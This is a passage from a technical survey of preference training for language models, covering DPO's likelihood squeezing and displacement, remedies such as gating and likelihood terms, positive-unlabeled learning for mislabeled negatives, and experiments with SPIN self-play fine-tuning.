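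*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, the smallest of those models. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and of rejected answers by 26.35, while raising that of the top output by 5.85. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of rejected ones. A drop of 11.90 makes a whole answer about 150,000 times less likely, but for a 100-token answer this is only about 11 percent per token. The gap between chosen and rejected answers still widened by 14.45, so the training went well by DPO's own measure.

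Both groups used fixed pairs of answers, neither of which came from the model being trained. Such answers often contain tokens to which the model gives very low probability, and using these as negatives causes the strongest squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a related finding for models that handle images and text. Squeezing occurs there with "easy negatives", on which the loss is already small but the gradient from the rejected answer remains large and noisy.

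Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when the negatives are the model's own samples, as in SPIN. In a toy classifier with 50 classes, pushing down the most likely class moved its probability to three other likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the top class and lowered everything else, including those same three. Ren and Sutherland didn't repeat the language-model measurements with fresh samples, because the samples change each round and a fixed set of test answers would not keep matching them.

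Even a fresh sample contains unlikely tokens. If every position looked like the four-option example, a 500-token answer would include about 200 tokens other than the top option, and about 10 of those would be the 0.02 option. Pushing down any of those 200 sharpens the distribution. Pushing down the other 300 offsets this on average, but only while the negatives still match the model's distribution. Self-generated negatives therefore avoid the worst case that Ren and Sutherland measured, but squeezing could still occur later in a round.

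### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing doesn't explain every drop in the probability of chosen answers. Where the chosen and rejected answers follow the same text, as they do at their first token, the softmax effects on all other tokens cancel, so the update raises the chosen token's score, lowers the rejected token's score, and leaves the others unchanged. If a model could adjust each score separately, the chosen token would always become more likely there.

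In practice, the chosen answer can lose most of its probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single words from a fixed list as the chosen and rejected answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes". They call the first displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

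They trace displacement to the way a model computes its scores. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and a token's score is the inner product of this embedding with the token's vector. A DPO step on one pair moves the embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen, with vector (2, 1), and "Never" is rejected, with vector (2, −1), while "Yes" has vector (−2, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), because the part they share, which might stand for negation, cancels. Moving the embedding by (0, 2) raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4.

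For longer answers the hidden embeddings themselves matter. Razin and colleagues add up the embeddings over all positions of the chosen answer to get $h^+$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $h^-$, and compute

$$\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\lVert h^+\rVert^2.$$

A higher value means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and in their theory it predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. They tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, as probability moved from the refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs from the training data prevented this.

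The theory predicts that self-play pairs should become more prone to displacement as training succeeds, because the model's own samples become more like the reference answers. Fresh samples would then reduce squeezing but increase displacement. The displaced probability could still go to good answers, in which case displacement would not reduce quality and might even add variety.

### Damping the negatives

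Mouiche and Bahi leave the pairs as they are and weaken the push on rejected answers that have already become very unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. At $s=0.20$ the gate is almost fully open, at 0.10 it is half open, and at 0.05 it lets through about 8 percent. A second version uses the answer's least likely tokens instead of the mean. On Pythia-410M, the two versions turned the fall of 11.90 in the chosen answers into gains of 1.17 and 1.30. Unrelated answers lost at most 3.86 instead of 27.55, and the gap between chosen and rejected still widened by more than 8.

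The gate would probably do little to fresh samples. Long samples from a model with the entropy of the four-option example have a geometric mean of about 0.39, well above the threshold. The gate would start to close only as training made those samples unlikely, which is also when the cancellation breaks down. Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on fixed pairs from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, so its value in self-play is still conjecture.

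Ren and Sutherland proposed instead to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when the negative pushes begin. After four passes of DPO, a ChatGPT judge preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one in 69 percent of comparisons, and a Claude judge did so in 60 percent. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, the same repair left the fall in chosen answers at 12.20 but reduced the loss of unrelated answers from 27.55 to 20.27. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser. It attributes squeezing to errors that grow fast in directions where the loss curves steeply, and penalises that curvature.

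Weakening the negatives may also hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO loss and finds that the negative half clearly affects the model only late in training, and only on material outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this effect may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

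### Adding a likelihood term

The most common safeguard adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers. In the four-option example with equally weighted negatives, such a term with weight $w$ stops the runaway. The pushes now balance at

$$p_\theta(i)=p_{\text{data}}(i)+\frac{p_{\text{data}}(i)-p_t(i)}{w},$$

provided that none of these values is negative. With $w=1$ the model ends at 0.40, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08. It still overshoots the reference shares, but only by as much as it originally fell short of them. A smaller weight allows more overshoot.

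In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tested DPO with the likelihood term included at a weight of 0.5. The model had four billion parameters and was trained on questions about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. Most of the rejected texts were answers from which GPT-4o-mini had removed figures and dates, and the rest were tool calls with the wrong tool name; none were the model's own samples.

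The term kept the average log-probability of the chosen answers almost where it began. At least 96 percent of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers, which became about a million times less likely per token, measured on the compressed model that Yuan trained. With the uncompressed weights, the gap was less than half as large.

The model still got worse at one task outside the preference data, sorting queries into five categories. Its accuracy fell from 94 to 64 percent, averaged over eight runs, and midway through training it often invented category names. Accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed. The log probability of the correct category labels fell by 1.47 per token, so the term protected the answers it applied to but not correct answers elsewhere. Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so the experiment can't show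 whether suppressing the negatives caused the damage or how much the term reduced it. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues did compare remedies, and filtering out similar pairs worked better than a likelihood term.

### Training only on wrong answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems trains a model on its own samples, raising the probability of answers that a checker marks right and lowering the probability of the others. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two parts of the training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, using 7,500 problems and eight attempts at each.

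They scored the models by pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that always repeats one approach can score well at $k=1$ but gains little from further attempts. In the table, GRPO is a standard method that uses both halves, and AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 hard problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
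|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as the standard method did, without lowering pass@256. Entropy stayed close to the original model's, whereas training on correct answers alone reduced it quickly. The AIME gain at 256 attempts is two problems, so the MATH column is stronger evidence. Neither column would show a loss of variety in style.

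Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how softmax works. Lowering a wrong token's probability raises the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have, and the pushes stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because their two objectives, raising the total probability of correct answers and lowering the total probability of wrong ones, are equivalent. The totals sum to one, so with unlimited samples the two objectives would have the same gradient. The difference in the table must come from limited samples, several updates on each batch and details of the loss.

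Limited samples alone could produce this kind of difference. Suppose the 0.30 and 0.08 options are both correct and the other two are wrong. The 0.08 option has a 51 percent chance of never appearing in eight attempts. In those batches, training on correct answers raises the 0.30 option and lowers the 0.08 option along with the wrong ones. Pushing down wrong answers raises both correct options each time the model gives the 0.60 answer. A rare correct approach can therefore disappear if training uses only correct answers and the approach happens not to be sampled.

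The finding only partly held in later tests. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. Training on wrong answers again kept entropy up, but it only matched a standard method at 32 attempts on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, and it damaged reasoning on a distilled DeepSeek model. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because training kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, which they avoided by adding back the correct answers at a tenth of their normal weight.

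Tang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the softmax arithmetic on a model's own samples. They strengthened or weakened the training signal on the most likely and least likely fifths of tokens. In wrong answers, stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, as expected from the four-option example.

In these experiments, a checker decides which outputs are negatives, so lowering their probability is informative from the first training step. Blanket labelling treats right and wrong answers alike as negatives, and their effects initially cancel. The results therefore support blanket labelling less strongly than they support the underlying mechanism, which is that lowering the probability of a model's own likely outputs can preserve variety.

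Higher entropy isn't always good either. YSS and colleagues studied reinforcement learning runs that reused each batch of samples for four updates, so the later updates used stale samples. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. Dropping the updates that their formula predicted would raise entropy kept training stable. Also dropping those predicted to lower it made the collapse come sooner, in one case at about 250 steps instead of 500. Entropy can therefore rise because a model is spreading probability over nonsense, and only inspecting the samples can distinguish this from a wider range of good answers.

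## What happens when good outputs are labelled bad?

A developer who marks every model output as worse than the reference set will mislabel the good ones. Statisticians study this problem as positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, in which a classifier trains on known positives and an unlabelled pool of positives and negatives. In their theory, false negatives can make up most of the pool without doing much harm. How the reference set was chosen matters more, and so does whether a network can memorise it.

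### A classifier that is wrong by a constant factor

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a search for proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. The database's records served as positives. There was no list of proteins that didn't belong, so the only other examples came from a general protein database, which contained some of the missing positives.

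Their analysis assumes that positives are "selected completely at random", meaning that every true positive has the same chance $c$ of carrying a label, whatever its features. A classifier trained to separate labelled records from all others then estimates

$$P(\text{labelled}\mid x)=c\cdot P(\text{positive}\mid x),$$

because a record carries a label only if it is positive and someone selected it. The naive classifier's probabilities are too low by the factor $c$, but they put the records in the right order. Dividing by $c$ corrects the probabilities.

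Elkan and Noto tested this on 2,453 known positives and 4,906 other records, including 348 positives they had already found by hand. A classifier trained with correct labels ranked a random positive above a random negative 99.1 percent of the time, and one trained with all 4,906 records labelled negative did so 99.0 percent of the time. Only 7 percent of those negative labels were wrong, whereas most could be wrong when the negatives are a strong language model's own outputs.

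### When 80 percent of the outputs are good

Suppose that 80 percent of a model's outputs are good and follow the same distribution as the reference set. The other 20 percent are bad, and nothing like them appears in the reference set. A discriminator trains on equal numbers from each source, so it sees 80 good model outputs for every 100 reference samples. Its ideal score for a good output is therefore

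$$\frac{1}{1+0.8}\approx 0.56,$$

and its ideal score for a bad output is 0. The 0.56 is Elkan and Noto's $c$, since 100 of the 180 good samples carry a positive label. In general the score is $1/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of true positives in the mixed pool, known as the class prior.

Four fifths of the negative labels in this example are false, yet the discriminator ranks every good output above every bad one. In the ideal case, self-play fine-tuning would remove the bad outputs and leave the mix of good ones unchanged. This holds even with an exponent of 10, because the density ratio is 1.25 for every good output and 0 for every bad one.

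The result changes if the good outputs are distributed differently from the reference set. For example, the reference set might be 90 percent formal letters and 10 percent casual ones, while the model's 100 letters are 48 good formal ones, 32 good casual ones and 20 bad ones. The ideal score is then 90/138, or 0.65, for a good formal letter and 10/42, or 0.24, for a good casual one. Casual letters score lower only because they are rarer in the reference set than in the model's output. If the reference set had no casual letters, even good ones would score 0, the same as gibberish.

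The random-selection assumption requires that every good output had an equal chance of entering the reference set. A style that OpenAI's models never use had no chance of entering SPIN's reference set. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing methods for biased selection either estimate each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions. A developer who knew that casual letters had a tenth of the usual chance of being included could count each one ten times, but weighting can't restore a style that had no chance of being included, because there are no examples of it to weight.

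### Correcting the loss

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a developer who knows $\pi$ can estimate a classifier's true error rate without any labelled negatives. Their version needed an unusual loss function. With the common hinge loss, and a pool that was 90 percent positive, their classifier for handwritten digits called almost everything positive. Later researchers extended the method to ordinary losses, and Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, adapted it for large neural networks. Their loss is

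$$\pi R_P^+ + \max\left(0,\; R_U^- - \pi R_P^-\right).$$

For a discriminator, the terms have these meanings:

- $R_P^+$ is the average loss on reference samples when their correct label is "good".
- $R_U^-$ is the average loss on the model's samples when their correct label is "bad".
- $R_P^-$ is the average loss that the reference samples would incur if their correct label were "bad".
- $\pi$ is the share of the model's samples that are really good.

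The subtraction removes the loss from good samples labelled "bad", leaving only the loss on the bad samples. This works if the good samples in the pool resemble the reference set, because both then have the same average loss under that label, so $\pi R_P^-$ equals the good samples' contribution to $R_U^-$.

Suppose a discriminator scores good outputs at 0.9 and bad ones at 0.1, and $\pi$ is 0.8. Under the label "bad", a good output has a loss of $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, and a bad one has a loss of $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11. The pool's average loss, $R_U^-$, is 1.86, of which the good outputs account for 1.84. Subtracting $\pi R_P^-$ removes that 1.84 and leaves 0.02. The ordinary loss would keep the 1.84, which pulls the score for good outputs down towards 0.56.

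Without the maximum, a flexible network can push the total loss below zero by memorising the reference samples and scoring them close to 1, which makes the subtracted term $R_P^-$ grow without limit. Kiryo and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The training loss kept falling, while the loss on new images fell at first and then rose. With the maximum, the loss on new images stayed low and ended below that of a classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 true negatives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on both estimators.

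The correction helps minority styles less than its purpose suggests. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an ideal score of $\pi$ times the density ratio, provided this never exceeds 1. Good outputs in the 80 percent example then score 1 instead of 0.56. But a style absent from the reference set has a density ratio of 0, so it still scores 0. The corrected and uncorrected scores both rise with the density ratio, so with unlimited data the correction changes the size of the rewards but not the ranking of outputs. Any improvement in the ranking must come from how networks learn from limited data.

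### The argument that harm grows with quality

Three groups of researchers have argued that labelling all of a model's outputs as bad does more damage as the model improves, because a larger share of the labels is wrong. To keep distinguishing the model's outputs from the reference set, the discriminator has to use details unrelated to quality. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) argue that if the learner is perfect, the discriminator must overfit to quirks of the expert's demonstrations, and good behaviour may earn as little reward as bad.

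This doesn't follow if the discriminator is ideal. When the model exactly matches the reference distribution, an ideal discriminator returns 1/2 for every output, so every output gets the same reward and training no longer pushes the model in any direction.

The argument does hold when a network is trained repeatedly on a finite reference set, because the network can learn to recognise individual reference samples and treat anything else as a negative, however good it is. It also holds when the sources differ in some irrelevant way, such as the lighting in a video or a habit of opening with a disclaimer. More data wouldn't help in this second case, because even an ideal discriminator would use the difference. Self-play fine-tuning is vulnerable to both problems.

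### Experiments on simulated robots

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, tested whether this memorisation happens. They used adversarial imitation to train a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object or stack one block on another. The discriminator received camera images from 50 expert demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. One version of the discriminator treated all the learner's behaviour as negative, and another used Kiryo and colleagues' corrected loss.

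On the walking task, both versions performed nearly as well as the expert. On lifting, the corrected version learned faster and nearly matched the expert, while the ordinary version levelled off at a lower score. On stacking, neither version matched the expert, but the corrected version did much better than the ordinary one.

Xu and Denil also tested the lifting discriminators on expert demonstrations held out of training. As training went on, the ordinary discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of these, although it continued to accept the demonstrations it had trained on. The corrected discriminator accepted both throughout. Both versions rejected held-out failures. An ideal discriminator would have treated the two sets of demonstrations alike, since they came from the same expert, so the gap is good evidence of memorisation. Ordinary remedies, such as randomly cropping and flipping the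 images, can reduce some of this memorisation. Without them, the uncorrected method didn't learn to lift at all.

In another test, the demonstrations and the learner's environment contained differently shaped distractor objects, so the discriminator could identify the source of any image without using the behaviour. The corrected version again did better. The theory doesn't predict this, because no image from the learner resembled the reference set in every respect and the true $\pi$ was arguably zero. Xu and Denil had fixed $\pi$ by hand, and a value above zero discourages a discriminator from rejecting everything. They point out that the loss only makes some proportion of the pool count as positive. The network's generalisation determines which samples those are. A good casual letter could therefore be accepted if the network represented it as similar enough to the formal ones.

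Żołna and colleagues measured the effect of false negatives more directly. Their learner followed written instructions, such as going to a yellow key, in a simple grid world called BabyAI. In one condition, they used the environment's record of success to remove the learner's successful episodes from the discriminator's negatives. The table gives success rates in percent, before and after this change, for demonstration sets of three sizes. The full set for the easiest task, going to an object, contained 125,000 demonstrations.

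| Task | 1/64 of the demonstrations | 1/8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3 → 99.5 | 86.6 → 99.5 | 98.7 → 99.7 |
| Pick up an object by location | 60.4 → 98.2 | 90.4 → 99.5 | 98.2 → 99.5 |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9 → 66.7 | 80.8 → 93.1 | 94.9 → 97.4 |

On the easiest task, the gain shrinks from 47 points to 13 and then to 1 as the reference set grows. This fits the view that false negatives are harmful because data is limited, although success rates near 100 percent also leave little room for improvement.

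The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong labels, because removing successful episodes also gives the discriminator information about which episodes failed. Żołna and colleagues therefore present it as a diagnostic tool, and their practical method needs no record of success. It pairs each of the learner's episodes with a different instruction chosen at random. An episode that reached a yellow key very likely fails an instruction to pick up a box, which makes it a true negative. Together with an extra discriminator that detects finished episodes, this method reached between 96.5 and 98.9 percent with 1/64 of the demonstrations.

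Neither of these studies measured variety, so a robot that always lifts the object the same way scores as well as one with many techniques.

### The same correction for images

Guo and colleagues applied the corrected loss to four kinds of GAN on five image datasets. FID improved in 19 of the 20 comparisons. For the standard GAN, it fell from 43.39 to 31.02 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.13 to 16.90 on small pictures of cats. The exception was a least-squares GAN on handwritten digits, whose FID rose from 13.47 to 13.96. Training on the cat pictures also became steadier. Across checkpoints taken every 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the standard GAN's FID fell from 33.92 to 1.99.

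It isn't clear that the improvement came from treating the generated images as unlabelled. Guo and colleagues also tried relativistic GANs, whose discriminator compares real images with generated ones and still treats the real ones as better. On CIFAR-10, that change alone lowered the standard GAN's FID from 43.39 to 33.63, most of the way to 31.02. On medium-sized cat pictures, the relativistic least-squares GAN had a better average FID than the corrected one.

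Their tests of $\pi$ raise a similar doubt. The share of good images among the generator's outputs should rise during training, so in their main experiments they raised $\pi$ gradually from 0.1 to 0.7. But when they compared four schedules on the cats, a constant 0.5 gave the best final FID, though it did badly at first and fluctuated. Perhaps the correction works mainly by restraining the discriminator, with $\pi$ setting how much. Their theory also puts the equilibrium at the data distribution, as in an ordinary GAN, except that the discriminator gives every image a score of $\pi$ instead of 1/2. FID combines quality and diversity, so we can't tell from these scores whether the correction reduced mode collapse.

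### Estimating the share of good outputs

The corrected loss needs a value for $\pi$, and Elkan and Noto warn that the data may not provide one. When the positives and the mixed pool come from separate sources, as they do here, $\pi$ can't be determined from the samples without further assumptions. In the 80 percent example, the discriminator would receive the same data if only half of the outputs were good and another 30 percent were bad but looked exactly like reference samples.

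If good and bad outputs never look alike, the developer can use the discriminator to estimate $\pi$. The developer sets aside some reference samples, trains the discriminator on the rest and averages its scores on the samples set aside. That average estimates $c$, and $\pi$ is $1/c-1$, so an average of 0.56 gives a $\pi$ of about 0.8.

For language models, this estimate could be badly wrong, because it measures how much of the output could pass for reference text rather than how much of it is good. If human and machine texts differ in punctuation or common phrases, the average score might be 0.95, which gives a $\pi$ of 0.05, even though readers might consider most of the model's answers good.

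People could also judge quality directly. If they read 400 random answers and find 80 percent of them good, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A language model could do the judging more cheaply, but its preferences may differ from people's. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies PU learning to that problem, using human-verified preferences as the positives and the machine judge's unverified preferences as the unlabelled examples.

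The estimate often doesn't need to be exact. Du Plessis and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer trains with a wrong value $\hat\pi$. The classifier behaves as if the class prior were

$$\frac{2\hat\pi-\pi}{2\hat\pi-2\pi+1}.$$

If the true value is 0.8, a guess of 0.7 acts like 0.75 and a guess of 0.9 acts like 0.83. The method fails if the guess is half the true value or less, so when the true value is 0.2, a guess of 0.1 is too low. A developer would therefore need a precise estimate for a weak model but only a rough one for a strong model.

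But a direct measure of quality may be the wrong value for $\pi$. Suppose a model writes 60 good formal letters, 20 good casual ones and 20 bad ones, while the reference set is entirely formal. Readers would put $\pi$ at 0.8, though only 60 percent of the output resembles the reference set. With 0.8 the loss subtracts too much, and the discriminator may stop penalising bad letters as well as casual ones. On the lifting task, Xu and Denil found that high values of $\pi$ made the discriminator classify everything as a success, low values made it classify everything as a failure, and 0.5 worked best.

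### PU learning in preference training

Developers have recently begun to apply these ideas to language models. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to self-play fine-tuning in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*. They first fine-tuned small models on a stronger model's answers, then compared several kinds of further training. One was DPO with the stronger model's answer always chosen and the small model's own answer always rejected, which is essentially a single round of SPIN. In their alternative, the small model's answers start out unlabelled. The small model ranks several of them, using the stronger model's answer as a guide, and is then trained on that ranking with DPO.

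A judge model compared each small model's answers with GPT-4o's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each small model won on one writing task and one set of geometry problems, counting each tie as half a win.

| Further training | Writing, Qwen2.5-7B | Writing, LLaMA3-8B | Geometry, Qwen2.5-7B | Geometry, LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 45.7 |
| More fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers | 35.2 | 37.2 | 67.8 | 60.8 |
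| DPO, own answer always rejected | 49.2 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 39.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked | 57.3 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Across the paper's six tasks, with two models on each, always rejecting the model's own answer lowered the win rate in eight cases and raised it in three. The paper gives conflicting starting figures for the remaining case. The geometry results are more telling, because more imitation of the stronger model helped there, while adding the model's own answers as negatives left it worse than before. On the writing task, imitation did even more damage, so the negatives can't account for all of the harm.

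Rejecting correct answers would explain the geometry results, but likelihood displacement could produce the same pattern. The ranked version also used several samples per prompt instead of one. Kou and colleagues describe their method as PU learning, but the ranking replaces the estimator with $\pi$, so the experiment doesn't test the correction.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, put the non-negative estimator inside a preference loss. To train a model to write like a particular person, they used that person's texts as positives and other people's texts as negatives. Most of what the others write would also be acceptable for the target person, so the false negatives are mostly shared vocabulary and ordinary competent writing. On five writing tasks, preference training without the estimator matched slightly fewer of the target's words than plain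 fine-tuning on the target's texts, but with the estimator it matched more on all five. For product reviews, the word-overlap score was 0.319 with plain fine-tuning, 0.315 with preference training without the estimator, and 0.353 with it.

They also examined a group of people who write alike. Uncorrected training sharply lowered the probability of the other members' texts, and the correction made the drop smaller. Blanket negatives therefore suppressed good writing in a language model, though these negatives were human texts rather than the model's own outputs. To set $\pi$, they adapted Elkan and Noto's method to numerical representations of each person's texts. The best value of $\pi$ was higher when the target person wrote much like everyone else, as the theory predicts. Their method also changed how the loss sets its dividing line between good and bad, so the correction may not account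 for the whole gain.

A single reference answer can also leave out good content. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' reports with radiologists' later readings of the same images. The reports left out 11 percent of cases of fluid around the lungs, 38 percent of partial lung collapses and 44 percent of enlarged hearts. When these reports are used as the standard, ordinary DPO teaches a model to prefer a report that omits a visible finding.

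Kobayashi and colleagues edited a model's own reports to create pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned a given finding, and rewrote the DPO loss with the PU estimator. The resulting models detected more of the findings that the original reports had missed. Doctors skip subtle findings more often, so the omissions weren't random. They therefore divided findings into narrow types by location and severity, such as a small left-sided effusion, and assumed random omission only within each type, with a separate value of $\pi$ for each. The approach requires a list of what a good report might contain, and nobody has a similar list of the styles a good story might use.

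## Does fine-tuning against its own answers narrow a language model?

Self-play fine-tuning can raise a language model's benchmark scores, but the published experiments provide little evidence about how it affects the variety of the model's answers. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy, and a model can become more accurate while its answers grow more alike. Researchers have measured variety directly in other preference-trained models, but their results conflict, largely because they measured it in different ways.

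### The SPIN experiment

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, using the model's own answers as negatives. Their main measure was average accuracy on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with successive gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. More than three quarters of the total gain came from TruthfulQA and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, while accuracy on general knowledge fell by about a point. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversational answers out of ten, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

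Chen and colleagues interpreted the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. The fourth round is not evidence of a limit, because its much higher $\beta$ allowed the model to change only a little.

Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set of 200,000 dialogues lowered the average to 57.23. DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 reached 61.31, less than SPIN achieved in two rounds without any rankings. These comparisons suggest that the model learned something from the negatives that it did not learn from the reference answers alone.

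*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, a later paper, reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same dialogues raised its GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25, whereas Chen and colleagues saw a slight fall. The fine-tuned model averaged 42.01 over ten benchmarks, higher than SPIN's best round in that test. Part of the gain may come from learning a prompt format, since the chat model started at 2.76 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while the untuned Mistral-7B it descends from scored 23.63.

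OpenAI's models wrote the reference answers, so any narrowing was probably towards those models' habits. An example in Chen and colleagues' appendix hints at this. The prompt asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with growth in nearby towns, and the reference answer begins by disclaiming access to the latest data. The original model's answer didn't begin this way, but its answers after each of the first three rounds opened with a version of the disclaimer. After the third round, it still went on to quote growth forecasts of 2.3 and 2.8 percent from a supposed 2019 report, so it had learned to give the disclaimer without learning to be cautious. With only one answer per round, we can't tell how often the model used the disclaimer.

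### Where the later rounds go wrong

Other groups found that SPIN often stops improving after a few rounds, and they proposed several repairs.

#### Mixing past opponents

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tested whether SPIN needs the older samples that make up half of its negatives. They trained Gemma-2B for three rounds. With negatives from the latest two models, average accuracy on the six leaderboard benchmarks rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. With negatives from the latest model only, it went from 46.63 to 46.69.

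Old samples should be risky, because they push a model further in the direction it has already moved. They may have helped here because this small model was still far from the reference answers and needed a stronger push in the same direction. If so, the benefit would disappear once the model had moved far enough.

Alami and colleagues also changed the frozen model in the DPO loss, to keep the trained model closer to its starting point. Their version combines the previous round's model $p_{t-1}$ with the original model $p_{\text{base}}$:

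$$p_0(y|x)\;\propto\;p_{t-1}(y|x)^{0.95}\;p_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{0.05}.$$

This protects a disappearing style only slightly. If earlier rounds had made a style a thousand times rarer, the mixture would raise its probability by a factor of $1000^{0.05}$, or about 1.4, before rescaling. A larger weight on the original model would protect the style more, but with weights above 0.2 the trained models stayed so close to the original that their scores barely improved.

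#### Scoring the two answers separately

Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's instability to a loss that flattens near the target. Their method, SPACE, scores reference answers and model answers separately. SPIN raised Mistral-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 49.33 by the third round, but the average fell to 48.57 by the fifth. SPACE raised the average in every round, ending at 52.43.

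The separate scores may not be the only reason, because SPACE's reward also corresponds to $\beta=1$, which avoids the overshoot of SPIN's usual 0.1. Over five rounds of SPIN, the GSM8K scores were 38.29, 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70. Repeated overshooting might produce swings like these, although chance could also explain some of them.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards during the first round. Under SPIN, the reward of the reference answers fell, and the gap between it and the reward of the model's own answers widened only because the latter fell faster. Likelihood displacement therefore happens with self-generated negatives, not just with the fixed pairs in earlier studies. Under SPACE, the reward of the reference answers rose in the first round and then hovered near zero. The displaced probability under SPIN must have gone to other answers, but Wang and colleagues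 didn't identify them. They could be many good alternatives or a few stock phrases.

Generating more negatives helped SPACE in the first round but not by the third. With one, three or seven model answers per reference answer, its average scores were 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06 in the first round, and 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75 in the third.

#### Adding a third answer

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN, which keeps SPIN's comparison between the reference answer and the latest model's answer. It adds a second comparison, with a tenth of the weight, that ranks the latest model's answer above one from the original model. This second comparison remains informative when the first no longer is. T-SPIN also drops the frozen model from the reward and uses the answer's log-probability alone.

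SPIN and T-SPIN both started from the same chat model that Chen and colleagues used. SPIN's average over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 41.14 in three rounds, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. T-SPIN reached 43.47, or 41.79 without the third answer.

#### Limiting the rewards

Li and colleagues point out that SPIN's loss does not limit the size of the rewards. Their chi-squared method pulls the rewards of reference answers towards a fixed positive number and those of the model's own answers towards a fixed negative one. A further penalty discourages large changes within a round. They trained three models for three rounds, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the results on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

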